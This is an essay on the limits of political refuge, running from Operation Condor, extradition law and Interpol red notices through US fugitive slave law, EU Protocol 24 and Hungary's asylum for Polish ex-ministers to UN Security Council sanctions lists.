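In February 1946, the UN General Assembly resolved that no refugee with "valid objections" should have to return to their country of origin, though it excepted war criminals and traitors. Under the constitution of the International Refugee Organization, which the Assembly approved that December, valid objections included a reasonable fear of persecution for any of the reasons now in the 1951 Convention except social group. The organisation helped only 73,000 people to return home and resettled more than a million elsewhere. UNHCR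 attributes this shift from repatriation to resettlement mainly to the Cold War, since Washington had come to believe that repatriation strengthened Soviet control over eastern Europe.

The fugitives had got out of the Soviet Union, and the armies holding them did not take orders from Stalin. Of the four conditions of refuge, they lacked only a state willing to admit them. Because the United States was independent of the Soviet Union, it could reverse its policy within months, though too late for most of those it had sent back.

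Some states outside the agreement did better. Sweden had about 30,000 people from the Baltic states. It urged them to return and accepted a Soviet offer of free transport, but had not decided to force them, according to a paper by the U.S. State Department (1946). But it handed over about 150 Baltic soldiers who had fought for Germany. Liechtenstein, which had about 12,000 inhabitants and no army, took in about 500 soldiers and civilians from a Russian unit of the German army in May 1945. A Soviet commission persuaded some of them to go home, but Liechtenstein refused to hand over the rest, many of whom later emigrated to Argentina.

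### Operation Condor

By early 1974 Argentina was sheltering thousands of people from Brazil, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay, most of them fleeing military governments. But it did not owe them protection under the 1951 Convention because, according to a United Nations study, it had limited its obligations to refugees from Europe when it joined the refugee treaties. In March 1976 Argentina's own army seized power.

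Four months earlier, Chile's secret police had invited their counterparts from Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay to Santiago to set up "something similar to INTERPOL" but "dedicated to Subversion", according to the agenda quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. They named the network Condor, after Chile's national bird. Brazil joined in 1976, and Peru and Ecuador followed in 1978.

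The members pooled their files on suspects in a data bank in Santiago and exchanged messages over a secret network called Condortel. An office in Buenos Aires coordinated operations, and members let each other's agents work in their territory. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay set up a unit called Teseo to kill opponents in Europe and elsewhere. The CIA obtained Teseo's rules, which required each member to contribute $10,000 and then $200 a month. An agent sent abroad would cost about $3,500 for ten days, plus $1,000 for clothes on a first mission.

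Sharing files made refugees much easier to find. The National Security Archive used intelligence records from four countries to trace what happened to Jorge Zaffaroni and María Islas, a Uruguayan couple living in Buenos Aires. By May 1976 Uruguayan intelligence was watching dozens of members of a Uruguayan guerrilla group in the city, and the couple disappeared in September.

Relief organisations' records were also useful to the police. On 9 June 1976 somebody stole refugee files from a Catholic charity in Buenos Aires, the National Security Archive reports. Two days later about 40 armed men who said they were police raided two small hotels. They took away 24 Chilean refugees, a Uruguayan refugee and the Paraguayan manager, according to an appeal by the *Campaña por la Abolición de la Tortura* (1976). The refugees were under UNHCR's protection. The kidnappers tortured all 26 people, released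 them within 24 hours, and threatened to kill them if they did not leave Argentina within 48 hours.

The most complete count of victims is Lessa's *Database on South America’s Transnational Human Rights Violations*. Francesca Lessa, who compiled it while at Oxford, included a case if at least two governments exchanged information about the victim, if foreign agents took part in the crime, or if the victim was forcibly returned to their own country. She has confirmed 805 victims between August 1969 and February 1981:

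| | Victims |
|---|---|
| **By type of crime** | |
| Illegal detention and torture | 382 |
| Murder or enforced disappearance | 367 |
| Kidnapping of children | 25 |
| **By place** | |
| Argentina | 559 |
| Uruguay | 137 |
| Rest of South America | 93 |
| Outside South America | 16 |

Nearly half of the victims were Uruguayans. The count covers a longer period than Condor itself. Lessa explained in Third World Resurgence that Condor ended in late 1978, although Argentina continued joint operations with some of its neighbours until early 1981.

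The American journalist John Dinges counted 654 victims from 1973 onwards, of whom 384 died. In *Condor’s Legacy, “Teseo,” and Assassination in Washington DC*, he describes the cases as carefully documented and the numbers as conservative. His death count is close to Lessa's, so the two researchers seem to differ mainly over which survivors to include. Both totals probably miss some cases, since the operations were secret.

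Exiles were much safer outside the alliance. After Chile's 1973 coup, some 40 countries offered to take in foreign refugees trapped there. Mexico and Venezuela gave visas to many Chileans, and about 14,000 refugees moved to Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand with international help. After Argentina's coup, nearly 3,000 refugees in Argentina left for Switzerland, France, the Netherlands, Canada and other countries, according to a former UNHCR official.

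Condor's squads followed some exiles to Europe. Dinges documented 15 operations there, of which 13 failed, apparently because the CIA had warned European intelligence services. In Rome, attackers working for Chile seriously wounded Bernardo Leighton, a Chilean politician, and his wife. The only person killed was Noemí Gianotti de Molfino, whom Condor agents had captured in Peru and taken to a hotel in Madrid.

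In August 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered US ambassadors to warn Chile, Argentina and Uruguay against assassinations abroad. The ambassador to Chile objected that this would harm relations with its dictator, Augusto Pinochet, and Kissinger cancelled the order. A few days later, on 21 September, Chilean agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb in Washington. Dinges thinks a direct warning would have stopped the attack. This is plausible, since Pinochet depended on American support, but nobody can be sure.

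Inside the alliance, the third and fourth conditions failed together. Argentina was not subject to Uruguay, but its rulers did not want to resist Uruguay's demands and let Uruguayan agents hunt people in Buenos Aires. When Letelier was killed in Washington, only the fourth condition failed, because the United States had admitted him and did not help to kill him. The six members that Dinges lists governed more than 80 per cent of South America's people, so exiles seeking safety generally had to leave the region.

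### Extradition and political offences

Most governments that want a fugitive back ask openly, through extradition. The requesting state sends a warrant and details of the alleged crime, usually under a treaty. A court in the other state normally checks that the conduct is a crime in both countries and that no law prevents surrender. A minister then usually makes the final decision. The requesting state may try the person only for the offences covered by the surrender, unless the other state agrees to more. Without this rule, it could request someone for alleged theft and then try them for treason.

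Early extradition agreements were often aimed at rebels and conspirators. Belgium, which had recently won independence by revolution, passed a law in 1833 that prohibited extradition for political offences, and many other countries adopted the same exception. The exception allowed a state to surrender murderers and thieves without taking sides in its neighbours' civil conflicts.

Treason is an easy case, but violence for political ends is harder. In *Re Castioni* (1891), an English court refused to extradite a man who had shot a member of a Swiss cantonal government, because the killing was part of an armed uprising. In *Re Meunier* (1894), the court agreed to send an anarchist to France for bombing a café and a barracks. The judges reasoned that a political offence required two parties, each trying to impose its own government, whereas anarchists opposed all government.

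Hijackings and bombings in the 1970s persuaded governments to narrow the exception for political crimes. The European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism, signed in 1977, listed crimes that members should no longer treat as political, including hijacking, hostage-taking and bombings that endanger people, though it allowed reservations. In 1984 an American judge refused to extradite Joseph Doherty, a member of the Irish Republican Army convicted of killing a British soldier, because he considered the crime political. The next year the American and British governments signed a treaty that removed the exception for most serious violent crimes. UN conventions on terrorist bombings (1997) and terrorist financing (1999) also removed it for the crimes they cover.

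These agreements still let a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds for believing that the real purpose is to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality or political opinions. This shifts the focus from the nature of the crime to the requesting government's motives. The change is reasonable for a bomber who would get a fair trial. But a judge may find it awkward to accuse a friendly government of bad faith, and a government can describe its peaceful opponents as terrorists.

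Y Quynh Bdap, for example, fled Vietnam for another sovereign state, Thailand, which sent him back in November 2025. Thailand has never joined the 1951 Convention. Bdap co-founded a group that defends the rights of the Montagnards, Indigenous peoples of Vietnam's central highlands. Vietnam accuses him of terrorism, but Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026) call the charges politically motivated in *Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the American research and advocacy group Freedom House. The two countries were still negotiating an extradition treaty, but a state can surrender someone without one if its own law allows it.

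### Misuse of Interpol

Interpol, which Condor's founders took as their model, helps police in 196 countries share information. It cannot arrest anyone. A government can ask it to issue a red notice, a request for police everywhere to find a person and arrest them pending extradition, but each country decides what legal effect the notice has.

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan were among the governments that broke this rule in 2025 by pursuing opponents abroad, according to Red Notice Monitor, a specialist blog. Interpol's review team has 45 people to check more than 10,000 red notices a year, as well as less formal alerts called diffusions. That is about one red notice per person every working day. Interpol's rules also require reviewers to presume that a government's request is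 reasonable.

Stricter checks have not solved the problem. Interpol introduced extra checks on Russian requests after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but still approved 90 per cent of them, according to leaked documents that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite. People named in these requests could complain only after Interpol had accepted them, and those who did won about half the time. The share of all Russian requests that were improper may be lower, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to complain.

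In May 2025 Interpol issued red notices for Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, two Salvadoran human rights lawyers in Spain. It later withdrew the notices as politically motivated, but the lawyers still faced extradition proceedings until Spain gave them asylum in 2026. A red notice for Aysoltan Niyazova, an activist from Turkmenistan, remained in force longer. Croatia detained her because of it in 2022, and Polish border guards stopped her because of it in September 2025. In February 2026 she reported that Interpol had invalidated it.

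A red notice weakens the fourth condition because it lets the persecutor use local police instead of sending its own agents. But Interpol's members, unlike Condor's, have not promised to hand anyone over. Kenya detained the Sudanese opposition politician Yassir Arman on a red notice in March 2025 and released him a day later, after recognising that it was political. Spain could reject El Salvador's accusations altogether. However, if an exile keeps crossing borders, police in each new country may again detain them on a political notice.

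### Reaching exiles inside the state of refuge

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments physically targeted people abroad, a practice called transnational repression. That brought Freedom House's total since 2014 to 1,375 incidents, by at least 54 governments in 107 host countries. China was responsible for more than any other government.

Freedom House's count covers killings, assaults, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. It leaves out spyware, online threats and pressure on relatives at home, which probably affect far more people. It also misses unreported kidnappings. Freedom House usually excludes immigration detention that does not end in deportation, unless there is evidence that a foreign government asked for it. In its new figures for the United States, it also left out people still in detention and deportees whose fate it could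 not establish.

These rules make the total a minimum and make change hard to measure, because an increase may reflect better reporting as well as more repression. The total is also cumulative, so it can fall only through corrections. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, gives earlier totals of 608 incidents in Freedom House's first dataset and 854 for 2014 to 2022.

Of the 126 incidents recorded in 2025, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations. Both normally require the host country's officials to take part, so more than three-quarters of the incidents seem to have depended on the host state. More than half of all the incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where neighbouring governments were helping each other.

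Kizza Besigye, a Ugandan opposition leader, disappeared in Nairobi in November 2024. He was visiting Kenya for a book launch and had not asked for asylum there. The Kenyan government first denied involvement, but in May 2025 its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan security officers had helped Ugandan agents take him. Officials defended the operation by citing Kenya's "national interest" and its trade with Uganda. Uganda put Besigye on trial for treason.

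Kenya had let the agents in, so its border did not protect Besigye, and the third and fourth conditions failed together, as they had in Buenos Aires. No other state protected him. Other exiles in Nairobi also have reason to worry. In January 2025, armed men there briefly abducted and assaulted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, who had fled Tanzania in 2020. Her movement blamed Tanzanian agents.

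Democracies rarely help foreign agents in this way, but their immigration systems can have a similar effect. The United States deported dozens of Iranian asylum seekers on chartered flights, including Christian converts and people who had protested against the Iranian government. An Iranian American legal group reported that US officials had let Iranian consular staff visit detainees beforehand to persuade them to return. Nobody has established what happened to the people on those flights.

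In October 2025, French police protected the exiled founder of a group that exposes abuses in Russian prisons. They moved him between safe houses while they looked for people suspected of planning to kill him, and then arrested the suspects. Few exiles get this much protection, and it works only if the police learn of a plot in time.

In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade. They were part of a larger group that had fled Xinjiang, where China was persecuting Uyghurs, and had hoped to reach Turkey. Other countries had offered to take the men but could not do so while Thailand held them. Thailand was legally independent of China but chose not to defy it. A Thai deputy foreign minister said that sending the men to China had avoided retaliation by Beijing.

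## Refuge inside a single state or union

Reaching another sovereign state did not protect the Uyghurs whom Thailand deported. It may not be necessary for refuge either. Large states contain many governments, and a person hunted by one may be safe under another. If a province could protect people even from the central government, refuge would be possible with only one sovereign.

### The internal flight alternative

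Officials can refuse an asylum claim if the applicant could live safely in another part of their own country. Lawyers call this the internal flight alternative. The 1951 Convention does not mention it. *The Michigan Guidelines on the Internal Protection Alternative* (Hathaway 1999) noted that governments were increasingly using it to turn down people who were in danger in only part of their country. The justification is that asylum is surrogate protection, a substitute for protection by one's own state, so a person whose state can still protect them somewhere within its territory does not need a foreign one.

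UNHCR's *Guidelines on International Protection* (2003) divide the test for an internal flight alternative into two parts. First, officials must name a particular area that the applicant can reach safely and has a legal right to live in, and be satisfied that the persecutor will not follow and that the applicant would face no new serious danger there. Second, they must ask whether this applicant could lead a relatively normal life there without undue hardship. Someone who would have to hide their religion or politics to stay safe does not have an internal alternative.

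If the persecutor is a private group, officials look at how far it can reach and whether the police would stop it. If the persecutor is the state, UNHCR presumes that no part of the country is safe, because a national government acts throughout its territory. The presumption normally extends to provincial and local officials, who get their authority from the state. UNHCR allows exceptions where the state controls only part of the country, and where a local authority clearly has no power outside its own region and something explains why the national government has not stopped it. A journalist fleeing a corrupt governor might fit the second exception if the national government opposed the governor but had not yet managed to remove them.

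British judges are less strict. In *Januzi* (2006), the House of Lords considered three people from Darfur whom the government wanted to send to Khartoum, the capital of the state whose forces and allied militias had driven them out. Lord Bingham described a spectrum rather than adopting a presumption. The more closely the persecution is linked to the state, and the more control the state has over the persecutors, the less likely the victim is to be safe elsewhere in the country. The Lords sent the three cases back for reconsideration. The two approaches will often lead to the same result, because both depend on whether the persecutor's power extends to the proposed refuge.

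UNHCR also requires lasting protection from "an organised and stable authority exercising full control over the territory", which is almost a description of a sovereign. A friendly clan or militia does not qualify, and an international organisation running an area temporarily usually does not either. But these are rules for deciding individual claims, often with little evidence, and they do not prove that a province could never defy the central government.

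### What the northern states could refuse

The United States before the Civil War is a good test, because its northern states had their own courts and police, had abolished slavery or were doing so gradually, and had many citizens who hated slave catchers.

The Constitution of 1787 limited what those states could do. Under its fugitive clause, a person who escaped from slavery in one state did not become free by reaching another and had to be "delivered up on Claim of the Party" entitled to their labour. Massachusetts could free an enslaved child whose owner had brought her to Boston on a visit, as its highest court did in 1836, but it could not free someone who had escaped to the state. In 1793 Congress authorised slaveholders to seize a fugitive, take them before a federal judge or local magistrate, and obtain a certificate of removal without a jury trial.

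Several northern states then passed "personal liberty laws", partly because slave catchers also kidnapped free Black people. Pennsylvania's law of 1826 required more proof than federal law and made it a felony to take a Black person out of the state by force in order to enslave them. New York and Vermont gave alleged fugitives a jury trial in 1840.

The US Supreme Court ruled on the Pennsylvania law in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Margaret Morgan had grown up in Maryland, where her parents' owner let the family live as if free but never formally freed them. In 1832 she moved to Pennsylvania with her husband, a free man. Five years later, the owner's widow sent four men, including Edward Prigg, to fetch her. A Pennsylvania magistrate refused to help, so they took Morgan and her children to Maryland without a certificate. At least one of the children had been born in Pennsylvania.

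Pennsylvania convicted Prigg of kidnapping, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Joseph Story held that a slaveholder could recapture a fugitive anywhere in the country if he did so without a breach of the peace, and that states could not obstruct this. But he also wrote that the federal government could not oblige state officials to help recapture fugitives.

Several states used this second point. In 1843 Massachusetts forbade its magistrates and jailers to help slave catchers, and Pennsylvania did much the same in 1847. The laws were effective because there were few federal judges, so slaveholders had often relied on local magistrates and jails. But they worked for only a few years, since Congress could hire its own officials.

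In the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Congress gave federal commissioners the power to decide slaveholders' claims to alleged fugitives without a jury and without hearing the alleged fugitive's testimony. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone back and $5 for releasing them, officially because a return involved more paperwork. Marshals could order bystanders to help, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. The historian Stanley Campbell found that federal tribunals sent back about four in five of the people whose cases they decided.

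In 1854 a commissioner in Boston ordered Anthony Burns returned to slavery in Virginia. Boston was probably as hostile to slavery as any large American city, so President Franklin Pierce's government used soldiers and marines to get Burns to the ship past a crowd that could not stop them. Supporters later bought Burns's freedom, and he became a pastor in Canada.

Wisconsin went further when its supreme court declared the Act of 1850 unconstitutional. The case began in March 1854, when a crowd in Milwaukee broke open the jail and freed Joshua Glover, who had escaped from slavery in Missouri. Federal officers arrested Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor who had helped to rouse the crowd, and the state court released him. In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859) the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the state court's decision, holding that a state court could not free a federal prisoner. Wisconsin's legislature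 rejected the judgment, but federal marshals arrested Booth again in 1860.

Northern states could therefore refuse to take part and could make recapture slow and expensive, but they could not lawfully protect anyone. Thousands of fugitives still lived in the North for years because slaveholders did not know where they were or did not think pursuit was worth the cost. Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist writer, lived this way in Massachusetts for seven years. In 1845 he published an autobiography that named his owner, then left for Britain, where supporters paid for his freedom. The publicity would have been much less dangerous if Massachusetts had been able to refuse a claim for his return.

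The obstruction was still enough to enrage the slave states. When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, its declaration listed thirteen northern states that had passed laws to prevent the return of fugitive slaves. Southern politicians usually defended states' rights against the federal government, but on this subject they wanted it to overrule the northern states.

### Canada and John Anderson

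Slaveholders had no right to recapture people in Canada. Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, restricted slavery in 1793, and Britain abolished it in most of its empire from 1834. In 1833 Upper Canada refused to hand over Thornton and Lucie Blackburn, a couple who had escaped slavery in Kentucky and then, with the help of a crowd, custody in Detroit.

Nobody knows how many people followed them. Abolitionists often spoke of 30,000 to 40,000, but they had reasons to exaggerate, since a large number showed both the cruelty of slavery and the need for donations. The published census of 1861 counted only about 11,000 Black people in Canada West, as Upper Canada was then called, though fugitives had reasons to avoid census takers. Using the handwritten returns, the historian Michael Wayne estimated that the Black population was at most about 23,000, many of whom had never been enslaved. The American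 census recorded 1,011 escapes in 1850 and 803 in 1860, but it relied on slaveholders' reports. The number who reached Canada was probably in the low tens of thousands at most, when the United States held nearly four million people in slavery.

Canada did not always refuse to return people who had escaped slavery. Early in 1842 its governor sent Nelson Hackett back to Arkansas, where he was accused of stealing a horse, a coat and a gold watch during his escape. Hackett seems to be the only person whom Canada formally surrendered into slavery. Later that year Britain and the United States agreed a treaty that listed extraditable crimes. The list left out ordinary theft, which would have covered almost anyone who had escaped on a stolen horse. It did include murder.

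John Anderson's case tested the treaty. While escaping from Missouri in 1853, Anderson stabbed Seneca Digges, a farmer who was trying to catch him, and Digges died. Anderson reached Canada, where a magistrate had him arrested in 1860. The United States asked for his extradition.

The treaty required evidence that would have justified a trial if the act had happened in Canada. The judges in Toronto disagreed about how to apply this test. In Missouri, anyone could lawfully seize an enslaved person who was travelling without a pass, so killing the captor was murder, but nobody in Canada had a right to seize Anderson, so there he could claim self-defence. On 15 December 1860 two of the three judges decided that Missouri's law applied and that Canada should give him up. The third refused to treat slavery as a lawful basis for an arrest.

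The dissent was right about the practical effect, even if it was wrong about treaty law. If Canadian judges had been required to adopt Missouri's view of who could arrest whom, the slave states' laws would have applied in Canada to any fugitive who had fought back against capture.

English abolitionists then asked the Court of Queen's Bench in London to intervene, and in January 1861 it ordered Anderson's jailers to bring him before it. Many Canadians who wanted him freed were offended that an English court had bypassed Canadian courts. Before anyone carried out the order, another court in Toronto released him on 16 February because the magistrate's warrant did not properly accuse him of murder. Parliament later stopped English courts from sending such orders to colonies whose own courts could issue them.

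Canada was no more sovereign than Massachusetts. It was a colony that London could overrule, and London tried to. Anderson was helped by the fact that Canada answered to London rather than Washington. American officials had to ask for him, and the British side could refuse, whereas in Boston the Americans only had to send soldiers.

### Sanctuary in English churches

In medieval England, a person accused of a serious crime could take shelter in any parish church for up to 40 days. They could then surrender for trial, or confess to a coroner and "abjure the realm", which meant swearing to leave England for ever through a port that the coroner chose. Those who abjured lost their goods to the Crown and could be hanged if they came back. A few great churches, such as Durham, Beverley and Westminster, had wider privileges and could shelter people for much longer, sometimes for life.

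Kings tolerated this partly because it removed criminals and brought in property. They were less tolerant when they wanted the fugitive themselves. In 1486 Henry VII's men took Humphrey Stafford, who had led a failed rebellion, from a sanctuary near Abingdon. Stafford argued that they had no right to remove him. The royal judges held that such a privilege needed a grant from the king and could not protect a traitor like Stafford. The government then executed him.

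Parliament went much further under Henry VIII. A law of 1531 made people who abjured stay in an English sanctuary instead of going abroad, partly because the government did not want to lose sailors and archers who could tell foreigners about England's defences. A law of 1540 denied sanctuary for murder, rape, robbery and several other crimes, abolished most of the special sanctuaries, and named eight towns to replace them. Parliament abolished sanctuary for crime in 1624.

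The Church could object to all this but could not stop it, especially after Henry VIII made himself its head in 1534. Until then it had answered partly to the pope, an authority outside England, and this probably helped sanctuary last as long as it did.

### Protocol 24 and the European Union

The European Union's members are sovereign states, but since 1999 a treaty rule has discouraged them from giving asylum to each other's citizens. The rule, Protocol 24, treats every member as a safe country of origin for the others. A member may consider a claim from another member's citizen if the applicant's country has suspended some of its human rights obligations in an emergency, or if the EU has begun or completed the first steps of its procedure against a government that threatens the union's basic values. Otherwise, a member can examine a claim on its own initiative, but it must tell the Council,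 where the member governments meet, and start from the presumption that the claim is "manifestly unfounded".

Spain asked for the rule after a dispute with Belgium. In the 1990s Belgium examined asylum claims from a couple whom Spain suspected of helping ETA, the Basque separatist group that killed more than 800 people. Belgium rejected the claims, but in 1996 its highest administrative court blocked the couple's extradition. Spain's prime minister, José María Aznar, thought it absurd that one democracy in the union should investigate whether another was persecuting people. His complaint is reasonable when the country has independent courts and defendants can also turn to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But membership of the union does not keep a government democratic, and UNHCR objected that the 1951 Refugee Convention does not exclude anyone from protection because of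 their nationality. Belgium announced that it would keep examining each claim individually.

EU citizens, unlike most refugees, have a right to move to other member states. A Czech Roma family can leave a town where skinheads attack them and look for work in Ireland. But moving does not protect people from prosecution by their own government. Since 2004 member states have used a European arrest warrant in place of extradition between them. A court in one country sends it directly to a court in another, ministers do not make the final decision, and there is no general exception for political offences. A court may still refuse if the person faces a real risk of an unfair trial. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 2018 in the case of Artur Celmer, a suspected drug trafficker who argued in Ireland that Poland's government had compromised its courts. The principle still stands, although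 Celmer eventually lost his case.

### Hungary's asylum for Romanowski and Ziobro

Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister behind Poland's court changes, ran the justice ministry from 2015 to 2023 for the nationalist Law and Justice party. After the party lost power, prosecutors began to investigate him and his former deputy, Marcin Romanowski. Both cases mainly concern a fund for crime victims, which the two men allegedly used for political gain.

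Romanowski went first. A Warsaw court issued a European arrest warrant for him in December 2024, Polskie Radio reported, and Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary gave him asylum the same month. He faces 19 accusations, including rigging grant competitions. Poland downgraded its diplomatic relations with Hungary in July 2025, and a Polish foreign ministry spokesman listed Romanowski's asylum as the first reason, according to Ukrinform's *Poland downgrades diplomatic relations with Hungary*.

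Hungary granted asylum in December 2025 to Ziobro, a former Polish minister wanted for 26 alleged crimes, according to Notes from Poland (2026). The EU had dropped its procedure against Poland in 2024, so Hungary had to rely on its power to consider a claim on its own initiative. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary grants asylum to former Polish Minister Ziobro and other polish citizens* reports that Hungary informed the Council on 23 December that it had given asylum to two Polish citizens, without naming them.

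Hungary's foreign ministry argued that Poland was in a rule-of-law crisis and that several people there faced "politically motivated persecution". Ziobro says he cannot get a fair trial while the present government influences the courts. He and Romanowski call the charges revenge for their investigations of people close to the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Their claims have some basis, since Tusk's government has brought charges against a number of its predecessors, including a former prime minister, and its justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, is also the chief prosecutor. Putting a politician in charge of prosecuting political rivals is a bad arrangement, but Law and Justice reunited the two posts in 2016, six years after an earlier reform had separated them, and Ziobro then held both.

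Critics see this as a favour between political allies. A critique on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) found "no credible indication" that Ziobro faced persecution on any ground in refugee law. DW's *Hungary* (2026) reported that only ten people received refugee or similar protection in Hungary in 2025, fewer than anywhere else in the EU. A government so reluctant to protect Syrians and Afghans is unlikely to have applied its usual standard to two Polish politicians.

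The critics have the better case. Prosecution for misusing public money is persecution only if it is a pretext, and Polish courts have not simply done what prosecutors asked. One annulled the warrant for Romanowski on procedural grounds. On 13 July 2026 another refused to issue a European arrest warrant for Ziobro, according to Teraz.sk's *Súd vo Varšave odmietol vydať európsky zatykač na exministra Ziobra* (2026). If Hungary doubted that Romanowski would get a fair trial, its judges could have applied the test from the Celmer case to his warrant. None of this shows that the men are guilty, and by July none of the former officials charged had gone on trial.

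Orbán lost an election in April 2026 to Péter Magyar, who had promised to extradite Ziobro on his first day in office. Reuters (2026) reported that Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, directed officials to have the embassy in Budapest issue Ziobro a visa. The previous September, Landau had hosted the event at which the administration argued that nobody has a right to asylum in the country of their choice. On 9 May, the day Magyar was sworn in, Ziobro flew from Milan to the United States. Poland had cancelled his passport, so he travelled on the document that Hungary had given him as a refugee.

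In June, Hungary's new government summoned both men to explain their asylum claims in person, Wprost reported in *Czarne chmury nad Zbigniewem Ziobrą?* (2026). By 2 July it had revoked their refugee status and travel documents, according to Reuters' *Hungary revokes refugee status of fugitive minister, Poland says* (2026). Their lawyer blamed strong pressure from Poland. Romanowski's whereabouts were unknown. Federalna's *Mađarska ukinula azil bivšem poljskom ministru pravde i njegovom zamjeniku* (2026) mentioned suspicions that he was in Serbia, which is outside the EU and its arrest warrant system. Serbia's chief prosecutor did not know whether he was there.

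Poland announced a formal request for Ziobro's extradition on 27 July, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland asks US to extradite former minister Ziobro over criminal charges* (2026), but the papers took almost a month to reach the State Department. Polskie Radio explains that if the US Justice Department takes the case forward, a federal judge's refusal would be binding, but the secretary of state could still reject a judge's approval. The process usually takes several months to a few years. Ziobro was still in the United States on 1 December, when Żurek promised further requests, according to Wirtualna Polska's *Żurek nie odpuszcza Ziobrze. Zapowiada kolejne wnioski do USA* (2026).

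Hungary's refusal was legally strong because Protocol 24 leaves the final decision to the member that receives the claim, and changing the protocol would need the agreement of every member, including Hungary. The EU also has no police force that could arrest someone in Budapest. Ziobro lost his refuge there because Hungarian voters changed their government, and the new one was free to decide differently.

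### A unit the centre cannot overrule

Hong Kong had much weaker guarantees against Beijing. After Britain returned it to China in 1997, the territory kept its own courts and border controls and had no arrangement for surrendering suspects to the mainland. Han Dongfang, who led an independent trade union during the Beijing protests of 1989, had been living there since 1993, when the mainland refused to let him return. After the handover he stayed for years, in exile from the Chinese government but on Chinese territory, and ran an organisation that supported Chinese workers.

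But China's legislature had kept the power to apply national laws to Hong Kong. In 2019 huge protests forced the city's government to drop a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland. The following June, Beijing imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. Under that law, mainland security officers operate openly in the city, and mainland courts can try some cases. Hong Kong's separate legal system had protected critics of Beijing for more than 20 years, mostly because Beijing had chosen not to use its power.

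A central government can override a refuge within its territory by changing the rules, as Henry VIII and Beijing did, or by sending its own officers, as Congress did in 1850. A lasting refuge therefore needs a power to refuse to surrender fugitives that the central government cannot repeal by itself, and control over who may make arrests on its territory. EU members have both, but a province that had both would in effect be a second sovereign, as would a member of a world federation that had the final say over fugitives.

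An internal refuge without these protections can still save people if the central government is weak, slow or uninterested. It can also give them time to leave. The crowd in Milwaukee could not have kept Joshua Glover safe in Wisconsin, but within weeks he was in Canada, where he lived for another 34 years.

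## Refuge from bodies that stand above states

Joshua Glover was safe in Canada partly because nobody could give orders to both Washington and London. Since 1945 the UN Security Council has had a power of that kind. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its fifteen members can identify a threat to international peace and issue orders that all UN members, now 193, have promised to carry out. Under Article 103, these obligations override those in any other treaty, in principle including the 1951 Refugee Convention. The Council comes closer than any other body to having authority over every state, but it is not a world government, because it has no army or police of its own and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

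The UN Security Council can order a state to surrender someone. In 1992 it required Libya to hand over two Libyans whom Britain and the United States accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, killing 270 people. Libya relied on a treaty that let it try the men itself, and asked the International Court of Justice for protection. The judges refused by eleven votes to five, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter the Council's order appeared to take priority over the treaty. Libya held out under sanctions until 1999, when it gave the men up for trial in the Netherlands. The men were not refugees, but the court's reasoning about Article 103 did not depend on what they were accused of.

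### The 1267 list

The Council more often acts against individuals by putting them on a sanctions list. The best-known list began with Resolution 1267 of October 1999, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The list first targeted the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden, and now covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

Any UN member can propose a name to a committee on which all fifteen Council members sit. The proposing government sends a statement of its case and whatever supporting documents it is willing to provide. If no member objects, the committee adds the name and publishes a short summary of its reasons. No judge takes part, no criminal conviction is needed, and the committee does not hear from the person first.

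A listed person faces an "assets freeze, travel ban and arms embargo", according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), a press release on a listing that March. Every state must freeze the person's money, though it can release enough for basic living costs. It must also stop the person from entering or crossing its territory. States may still admit their own citizens and anyone whose presence a court case requires. Other exceptions need the committee's permission.

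These exceptions do not suit someone persecuted by their own government, because the only country still open to them is the one they need to leave. The travel ban does not require states to send anyone back, so non-refoulement can still protect a listed person who has already arrived somewhere. But a state needs the committee's agreement to admit a listed person who is still on the way.

A government that tried to use the list against its exiles would need the other members of the committee to agree. What's In Blue's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing on the Council's work, describes a request by China and Pakistan to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that had claimed a large attack in Pakistan. France, Britain and the United States reportedly blocked it, citing too little evidence of links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. In February 2026 France observed that the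 committee had added only one name in three years. Rivalry among the Council's members therefore gives people some protection from being listed, much as rivalry among states can help a refugee. The need for agreement can also keep someone on the list, since for years a single member could block a removal.

### Youssef Nada in Campione

The committee listed Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman of about 70, in November 2001. The United States had proposed his name and had blocked his bank's assets two days before the listing. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) describes his case. Nada had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres inside the Swiss canton of Ticino. Lake Lugano lies between the enclave and the rest of Italy.

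Switzerland barely enforced the travel ban at first, and Nada kept a special permit to cross the border. In 2003 UN monitors complained that he was moving too freely, so Ticino revoked the permit. He could no longer lawfully leave Campione, even to visit the rest of Italy. When he asked in March 2004 to enter Switzerland for medical treatment and legal proceedings, officials refused within three days. They later allowed him a one-day trip to Milan in 2006 and a two-day trip to Switzerland in 2008. He used neither, and the Strasbourg judges could see why someone of his age might find the time too short.

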